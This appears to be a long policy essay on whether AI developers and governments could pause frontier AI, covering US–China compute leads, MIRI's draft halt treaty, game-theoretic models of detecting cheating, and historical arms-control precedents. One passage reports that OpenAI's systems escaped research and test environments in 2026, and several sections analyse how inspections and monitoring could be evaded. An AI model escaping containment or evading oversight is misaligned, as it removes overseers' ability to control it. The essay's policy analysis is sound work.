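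These months are also a poor test of the premise because the two companies slowed down at roughly the same time, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. Companies that never paused might have gained the most, but a few weeks are too short to reveal it. A new model takes months to build and sell, so any loss of customers or researchers from OpenAI's 11-day pause in September may not be noticeable until well into 2027. The pauses do show that a leading company can stop important work for a few weeks without collapsing, but they don't show what would happen if it stopped for a year.

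Companies may accept a longer delay if their rivals must wait too. Anthropic is testing a rule that, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model to make the next generation more capable. During that time its researchers can study the model, and may use it for safety and security work if they judge it safe. The rule is meant as a first step against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, which is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is testing alone. A company a few months ahead could lose most of its lead by waiting 90 days alone for each new model.

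OpenAI's latest proposal also relies on common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would start with a threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. To compare models, they suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Developers would have to agree on the measure and on what each threshold requires, which may be difficult. After Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

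### A leader's influence on its rivals

Amodei thinks rivals often copy a company that slows down, whereas the premise assumes they would carry on unchanged. He calls this copying a "Race to the Top". For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

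Something like this may have happened with the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted first and OpenAI promised to match within days. But OpenAI was also under pressure from its own security failures, so it might have accepted evaluators without Anthropic's example. Accepting evaluators also requires a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay. A rival can admit them and keep training at full speed, but if it copies a six-week delay, it gives up the six weeks it could have gained.

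A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but Amodei admits that staying in the lead, as his strategy requires, speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic would stop, whatever its rivals did, if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

### When a company should accept losing ground

A company that cares how AI turns out, as well as who builds it, might slow down even if it expects to lose ground. One of StanislavKrym's readers used illustrative figures to defend Anthropic's decision not to stop alone. The reader argued that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by leaving the race.

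Let w be the company's chance of reaching superintelligence first, a the chance that things go right if it does, and b the chance if a rival gets there first. The overall chance of a good outcome is

w × a + (1 − w) × b

If w is one third, the chance is about 67% on the reader's figures. If the company stops, w is zero and the chance falls to 60%. So the company does more good by staying, unless competing with it leads every developer to take more risks and this lowers both a and b by more than seven percentage points.

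Suppose the company slows down instead, and the extra time for safety work raises a from 80% to 85%. A good outcome then becomes more likely overall as long as w, the company's chance of being first, stays above about 27%, which means the company could give up about a fifth of that chance. On these numbers, the company does lose ground by slowing down, but it would be wrong to conclude that it shouldn't.

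The result depends on how much safer the company thinks slowing down would make its AI. Another reader guessed that Amodei puts the risk of doom below 1% if Anthropic gets there first. A leader that confident would expect to gain little from more time. If a company that gets there first already has a 99% chance of avoiding doom, and slowing down would raise that to 100%, then slowing down is worthwhile only if it reduces the company's chance of being first by less than one fortieth. The heads of several companies could each believe that theirs is the safest, and each would then have a reason to hurry that the others would not accept.

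### The objection applied to countries

American officials answered the calls for pacing in September 2026 by pointing to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but the United States had to stay ahead. Qi (2026) relays both statements from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins".

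Their positions differ. Johnson objected to a moratorium, which would stop development rather than slow it. Bessent's statement is compatible with any rule that keeps the United States ahead, and some slowdowns might do that. Trump objected to slowing down at all. He assumed the race would have a single winner, which makes even a small loss of ground look serious.

Amodei shares part of their concern. He has written that China taking the lead in AI would be gravely dangerous for Americans and everyone else, and he told CBS News that China's possible refusal to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. He hoped that slowing down would add a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but he says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, the United States would lose its lead before it had gained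 the time he wants.

### How far behind China is

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk examined whether China would maintain its pace. It concluded that the United States could slow down and stay ahead more easily than many people think, perhaps even without an agreement with China.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer.

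Other measures make the gap look smaller. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That figure is consistent with a gap of seven months. If the best models gain only a few points in half a year, a model that far behind will score only a few points lower.

The gap would probably be larger if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. They learn partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can also use methods that American companies have already proved, buy training material months later at a lower price, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another.

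The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated how much distillation narrows the American lead over China. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half, to 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch observes. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole narrows the gap somewhat more, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without it.

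IFP had little evidence for its estimate of the effect of distillation, and other estimates vary widely. If Chinese companies use their compute much more efficiently than IFP assumes, most of their progress is their own, and an American slowdown would slow them only a little. ChinaTalk doubts they are that much more efficient, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and good ideas about efficiency spread in both directions. China's supply of compute could also change.

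### What limits on development would cost

A government could slow AI development by limiting the compute or methods that companies use. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, mainly because each advance in AI requires several times as much compute as the last. Giving up a large share of compute therefore causes a shorter delay than one might expect.

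The 16-fold advantage in IFP's figures is four doublings. If these are worth 13 months in total and each is worth the same, one doubling is worth roughly 3.25 months. The table assumes that China's compute doesn't change and that drafting always recovers half of the lead.

| Share of US compute given up | Remaining advantage in compute | US lead without drafting | US lead with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
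| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Seven eighths | 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

American companies could give up half their compute and still lead by almost five months, because the cut would set American AI back by only about three months. This also means that limiting compute is a weak way to slow AI development. A government that wanted a delay of a year or two would have to cut far more, and American companies would then lose their lead.

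The effect of limits on methods is harder to calculate. One proposal is to restrict the use of AI in AI research. METR's researchers thought that help from AI accounted for much of Anthropic's faster progress. If a restriction halved the speed of American progress while China kept its present speed, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month, so a seven-month lead would last 14 months. It would last longer if China also slowed down, and less long if Chinese companies sped up by automating their own research.

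A serious weakness in the case for slowing alone is that a country that automates AI research could close a seven-month gap in much less than seven months. AI research consists largely of writing software, and coding is where China is closest to the United States and appears to have gained most from following it.

A complete American halt would go further than either policy that ChinaTalk considers. Chinese companies could keep copying American work until they caught up, which would take about seven months at their present speed. After that they would have no one to copy, and if the estimate of 13 to 14 months is right, their own compute would not be enough to put them ahead until then. So a six-month American moratorium would use up most of the lead without necessarily ending it. Johnson's warning is stronger against a longer moratorium, and a ban of several decades by the United States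 alone would almost certainly put China ahead.

### What delayed release would cost

A government could instead let companies keep building but make them test each new model for longer before release. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. It considers this policy anyway because American regulation seems to be moving in that direction.

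Delayed release would probably do the least damage to the American lead. If American companies held every model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from during that time. The gap between the two countries' best systems might stay the same or grow, to about 13 or 14 months at most, since by then China would be relying entirely on its own work.

The American models available to customers would be six months older, so Chinese products would compare better with them and American companies would earn less. ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese laboratories.

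Of the two policies, longer testing before release loses a country less ground but also does less to reduce the danger of losing control. It could keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would not protect anyone from a model that escapes before its release. OpenAI's systems escaped its research and test environments in July and September 2026. Altman has said that frontier companies' older safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models, and that the industry now has to make development itself safe.

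American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says hired testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If such defences keep working, the American lead should grow towards 13 or 14 months, which would make a slowdown less risky.

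Anthropic's defences against copying may not last. The company itself expects attackers to find ways around them, and resellers in China offer access to its models through foreign intermediaries. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its coding ability, because the changes it makes to a program remain visible. A Chinese company can test whether the code works and train its own model on the code that passes.

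### How China responded

Chinese officials and scholars have treated American calls for pacing as an attempt to hold China back. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and malicious competition would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests. TechRadar reported that Beijing described the calls as part of a "Cold War playbook".

Qi quotes several Chinese experts who make the charge more directly. Ma Jihua, who studies the telecommunications industry, argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would really slow down itself. OpenAI's 11-day pause, which began four days after the article appeared, and Anthropic's delay are evidence against that prediction, though both were short.

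His suspicion about motives has more support. Amodei urged the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports to China and to act against distillation, and he presents these measures as part of the same plan as pacing. To Americans, the measures make a slowdown safer by protecting their lead, but to China, the plan means both slowing down and staying behind. A government that sees it that way has little reason to join, even if it believes the safety warnings. But whether Amodei wants to preserve an American lead doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous.

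The most detailed Chinese reply to the latest appeals from Amodei and Altman came in early December 2026, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Senior figures in Chinese AI rejected the appeals, the Free Press Journal reported, citing the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thought that evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

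Neither man rejected every limit. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wants to require companies to report incidents. Amodei's proposed speed limit also targets AI systems that change AI systems, so it partly overlaps with Gao's exception. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who chaired the discussion, raised a difficulty for both of them. A developer might not be able to tell beforehand that a new model will exceed its limits.

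After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. By December the status of both was unclear. Bessent and He Lifeng, China's vice-premier, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject when Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen in November.

Congress may act before the dialogue produces anything. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill. The White House may resist it. A law along the lines of Amodei's principles would spare each American company from slowing down alone, but the United States would then be the first of the two countries to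 face the consequences of doing so.

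## What it would take to verify and enforce a halt

The argument from competition also assumes that rivals would refuse to halt together, or would cheat if they agreed to. Whether they would agree depends on how much their leaders fear catastrophe compared with defeat. But even two governments that wanted a halt would need a way to detect cheating early enough to respond.

In November 2025 MIRI published the most detailed plan for verifying and enforcing a halt, a draft agreement with commentary on each article. It is meant for governments that distrust each other, so most of it concerns inspection. MIRI admits that the political will to sign it does not exist. It suggests that governments begin with openness and confidence-building measures and add the rest in stages.

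### Members and vetoes

The United States and China would lead the agreement, but MIRI wants every country to join. It estimates that if only those two paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members could own and use AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

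An executive council would make the main decisions, at first with only the United States and China as members. A technical body would run the inspections and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Each council member could veto its decisions.

The veto may be the only way to get both countries to join, but it weakens the inspections. Members could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block one on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model for these visits, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. MIRI partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts, with full access to the technical body's data. The other country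 would also learn something from a refusal.

### Training runs and chips

The limits on training match those in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, which would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train an equivalent model the same way. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

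Before a supervised run, developers would show the technical body their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Developers could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even if it exceeded the upper limit.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing operations are easier to measure, provided inspectors know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

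Intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s because of its size and electricity use. MIRI thinks they could probably find one with 10,000, is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For clusters too small for intelligence services to find, inspectors would depend on sales records, local police and informers, and a government hiding its own chips could obstruct all of these. At the speed MIRI assumes, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors could therefore miss a small breach, but would have much longer to find an attempt to train a far larger model.

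New chips would be easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

Inspectors would also need to tell whether people are using chips to train a new model or to run an old one. With 2025 methods, chips exchange data much faster when training a model than when running one, so slow cables between them would let a company run a chatbot but not train its successor. Inspectors could add cameras and power meters, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. MIRI hopes that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do much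 of this remotely, and cites an estimate that the best versions would take two to five years to develop.

This plan assumes that people cannot use existing models to make much progress towards superintelligence. MIRI thought that was still true in August 2025. If METR's researchers are right about how much AI now helps Anthropic improve its models, inspectors would also have to watch what people do with existing models. MIRI considers that much harder than detecting a training run.

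### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

A limit on operations allows more capable models as training methods improve. MIRI cites research showing that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / 3⁵ after five years, or about 4 × 10²³, which is less than half the 10²⁴ limit. The table also shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring, would need for the same training.

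| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 11 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 30 hours |

Limits in arms control treaties do not usually erode this way. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, and a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was then.

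Governments could lower the limits every year to keep up with more efficient training. If efficiency tripled annually, they would have to cut the limit on training from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ operations within five years. They would also have to cut the largest cluster allowed without monitoring from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and soon afterwards they would be monitoring home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try.

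It therefore proposes restricting research to slow the improvement itself. The restrictions would have to be very effective to protect a ban lasting decades. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would stay above the 10²⁴ limit for 30 years only if training efficiency improved by no more than about 17% a year, whereas in the past it has tripled each year.

A halt might slow progress even without a ban on research, since companies test new methods by running large experiments. But progress is uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A secret discovery of that size would give inspectors little warning.

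### Policing research

Under the draft, members would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Teaching or publishing forbidden research would also break the rules. The United States has long treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, but its Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech.

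Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. Governments could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. MIRI concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

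Informers might notice violations that inspectors miss. Members would have to offer asylum to people who report violations, protect them from retaliation, and void any contract that forbids them to speak. Some people working on a secret project might fear superintelligence themselves and so have a reason to report it.

Critics object that these measures require intrusive surveillance. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse these powers, but thinks the present course is more likely to end in tyranny because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That is a reasonable answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is a century away would see little reason to accept the surveillance.

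Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring a halt would require. They also expect that, even if a halt works at first, better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They have more hope for joint research on safety, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. But shared safety research would reduce the danger only if someone solved the problem before superintelligence arrived, and a halt is meant to provide that time.

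### Violators and non-members

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone building superintelligence, including a country that had never joined. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, stop once the threat ended and annex no territory.

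These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less believable against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because an attack on either one's data centres could lead to nuclear war. If either cheated, the other's most realistic response would be to resume its own AI development, which would be useful only if it did so before the cheater was too far ahead.

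### How quickly someone must discover cheating

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time there would be to respond to a violation. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months apart agree to pause. Before the pause, 81% of the follower's progress came from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the follower secretly resumes work when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

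Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. In his model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the speed of a secret programme's research doubles with each year it waits to start. After one year of the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months, although the gap in capability had not changed. Gan uses the term "response window" for the time available to respond to a secret advance.

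He combines this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country receives 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer receives 3.2 and leaves its rival with 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both receive 1.0. Let p be the chance of discovery within the response window. Cheating does not pay if

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This holds when p is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. So even unreliable monitoring can deter a country, because being caught means losing the benefits of the pause.

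A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of discovering it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires m = 0.383 / w. Each country loses 27 × m to monitoring and gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27. At that rate, inspectors take 18 months on average to discover cheating, and the window has to be at least 6.9 months long. After 18.9 months of the pause, the window becomes shorter than that.

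| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time to discovery needed to deter cheating | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The agreement lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and never begins if it costs twice as much. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering cheating, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify that they are doing it, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

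Agreements between closer rivals can't last as long. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so the two would need cheaper monitoring before they could agree. When the two countries are equally capable, the length of the agreement depends on how long a lead would have to be to prove decisive. If a lead would have to be 12 months, the agreement lasts 12.4 months, but if six months would be enough, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost.

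Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. More generally, he finds that the time to respond shrinks during a pause if compute keeps growing. Governments could slow that shrinkage by limiting chip production, as MIRI's draft would allow. Keeping most existing chips under inspection would gain them even more time. In Gan's example, the cheater uses all its usual compute. A secret programme with only 1% of that compute would do its own research at a tenth of the speed, though it could still copy what the leader had already done.

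### What deterrence leaves out

A monitoring system that makes cheating unprofitable can still leave it likely to succeed. If the system has a 32% chance of discovering cheating in time, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Reducing that to 10% would require six times as much monitoring, and at the start of the pause each country would have to give up about 5.2 for a gain of 1.5. The 68% chance of success matters if a government might cheat out of overconfidence or because it misjudges its rival.

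The threat to resume development must also be believable. In the scenario Gan uses for his physical model, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed that would rather let the rival advance than restart the race, so the threat would not deter the rival. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. When Gan assumes a much lower risk, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

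So even very great danger doesn't guarantee a stable agreement. But Gan assumes that each country would rather cheat successfully than keep a joint pause. Leaders who feared their own superintelligence as much as their rival's would be in a trust dilemma, where inspections would only have to reassure each side that the other is honest.

Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the country that provides it. An enemy could use a register of data centres as a list of targets. MIRI even sees an advantage in gathering chips in a few places, because other countries could disable them more easily.

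### A five-year pause

Gan examines Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue development until 2035, pause when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause they declare their compute, open their research to each other and train models only in data centres that inspectors audit.

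A five-year pause would last much longer than any of the agreements in Gan's main example. If the two countries were equally capable and a 12-month lead were decisive, his formula would give each of them only about 16 days to respond once the pause neared its end. The comparison is rough, because his example begins when AI can automate programming and Plan A pauses at a later stage. Still, it suggests that inspections good enough in 2035 may be far too slow by 2039.

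Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or agreeing to restart earlier. Plan A also leaves six years between signing the agreement and pausing, which should be long enough to develop the on-chip devices that MIRI wants if the estimate of two to five years is right. But by 2035, the two countries would have much more powerful AI to help them cheat or catch each other cheating.

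### Why earlier bans held or failed

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the work could create dangerous germs. Scientists observed this voluntary moratorium until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety guidelines. The guidelines still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

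The moratorium was easy to keep because it was short, it affected a small field that depended on public money, and the scientists would have been among the first infected. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, and Genentech, one of its first companies, was not founded until 1976. The 2023 open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause of similar length, but they already had customers and investors, and none of the leading ones stopped.

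Bans on cloning people have also held, with almost no inspection. Dozens of countries have outlawed cloning human babies since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has confirmed a case. But few people want to be cloned, animal experiments often fail, and a country gains no obvious power from having clones. A ban on something more desirable might not have survived with so little policing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A court sent him to prison, but only after the girls had been born.

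The Partial Test Ban of 1963 depended more on detection. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect an explosion from far away. They could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and Moscow and Washington failed to agree on inspections, so the treaty left underground tests legal. The two superpowers conducted more tests after 1963 than before. MIRI takes the treaty as a precedent for starting with what governments can verify. But a ban on large training runs alone could similarly push developers towards better algorithms, which are harder to detect.

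The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped to launch the treaty but secretly built a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. The response windows in Gan's example last a year at most.

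Early discovery isn't always enough either. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, demanded a special inspection in North Korea after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused. Other countries had 13 years to respond but did not prevent its first nuclear test in 2006.

| Ban | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Who had to hold back? | What did they give up? |
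|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Partly, when scientists published | A small scientific field | A few months of some experiments |
| Human cloning | Usually only after a birth | Biologists and fertility doctors | Little profit |
| Nuclear tests above ground, from 1963 | Yes, from abroad | Three governments | Little, since they could test underground |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Rarely | All member states | A weapon that is hard to use in war |
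| Advanced AI | Large data centres, but not all research | A few companies, mostly in two countries, and later perhaps many more | Large profits and possible military power |

Large training runs resemble above-ground nuclear tests because few organisations can afford them and other countries can see the data centres. Research on algorithms is more like the Soviet biological weapons programme, since a government can hide it in ordinary buildings and its rivals may need an informer to discover it. A treaty to stop both would be much easier to verify in its first years, while dangerous systems still required enormous clusters.

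AI differs from all of these cases in how much profit companies would give up, as Anthropic's record share sale suggests. MIRI would reduce the loss by letting companies keep selling access to their existing models, much as the test ban let governments keep testing underground. But investors have also paid for future models, and a halt lasting decades would prevent most of those from being built.

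## How likely success must be for a halt to be worth pursuing

Governments will probably not agree to a joint halt soon, and one that began might collapse within a few years. These low odds don't by themselves make campaigning for a halt a waste of effort, though critics often conclude that they do. People sensibly apply for jobs that fifty others want, because an application takes only an evening and a rejection leaves them no worse off. Some critics believe that a half-successful halt, by contrast, would leave the world in more danger than no halt at all. If they are right, that is a much better argument against trying than the low odds.

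Grace noticed that people worried about AI often demand better odds from a slowdown than from their other plans. Some had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, yet they dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She doubts that a slowdown is much harder than making superintelligence safe before anyone else builds a dangerous one, though she doesn't claim it would be easy.

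In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander reviewed a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. He wrote that arguments that a pause is impossible "mostly don't argue against trying". A government can negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough other countries do, so it would lose little if China refused. The one exception he allowed was that opening talks might create irresistible momentum towards a treaty rigged against the country that proposed it.

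### Four meanings of "infeasible"

People who call a halt infeasible may mean that it is physically impossible, against the parties' interests, or politically unlikely at present, or that it would not last. Only physical impossibility would make trying pointless.

A government can shut down one company's AI systems, but may achieve little by doing so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order.

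Physical limits could make a halt harder to maintain later, if people can eventually train dangerous systems on laptops. Alexander tried an online forecasting tool that predicted a technological "singularity" in 2040. Even when he assumed drastic limits on everyone's computing power, he could not push the date beyond 2070. Still, a thirty-year delay would be very long by the standards of AI research.

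Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted him while urging the administration to test whether China was open to an agreement. Bessent is right if halting is against China's interests whatever the United States does. But if China would halt alongside the United States, his statement is a reason to ask China to join a halt.

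A halt can also be in the interests of both the US and China but have too little political support. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that only political will is missing. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each frontier company, with access to its messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The political odds of a halt can change quickly. Grace gives the example of February 2020, when many people changed their minds about Covid-19.

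Finally, a halt might begin and then collapse. An October 2026 opinion piece in Mint argues that there is little hope of sustaining a pause while the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other. Grace thinks people too readily treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. A one-year delay gives the world's eight billion people more time to do useful research, change their minds or settle a dispute between governments. A halt that collapses after three years has therefore achieved something, unless the collapse itself makes AI more dangerous.

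### One standard for unlikely hopes and unlikely harms

People who make the argument from improbability want strategy to aim at a very good outcome even if its odds are modest. If they would pursue such an outcome at odds of one in five, they cannot dismiss a treaty just because its odds are one in five. They may still think that a treaty would do less good, or that failing to get one would do more damage, but they have to argue for that. In both cases, what matters is how much an effort changes the odds.

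The same standard applies to critics' alternatives to a halt. The Australian Institute of International Affairs would rather control AI's most dangerous uses than try to stop AI. But the institute acknowledges the fair objection that if nobody can verify what frontier systems can do, other restraints may not hold either.

People who give priority to unlikely catastrophes must also count the ones a ban could cause. A worldwide ban might lead to a permanent police state, which would be an existential catastrophe. If a ban cut the risk from AI by ten percentage points, a 1% chance of such a state would cancel about a tenth of that benefit, and a 10% chance would cancel all of it.

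Alexander thinks worrying about world dictatorship is silly in this case, because treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. He expects voters who dislike AI to turn against a ban once it affects their laptops. But he also thinks a world without AI has at least a 50% chance of ending in extinction or severe decline within a century, partly through rising totalitarianism. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, objected that a clumsy worldwide ban on AI was no more far-fetched than that scenario, and that Alexander should not take one possibility seriously and dismiss the other.

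Alexander could not see how a decades-long pause would come about, but he conceded that it might, because governments often effectively ban things just by making them annoying to do. He still thought this more likely than a global police state.

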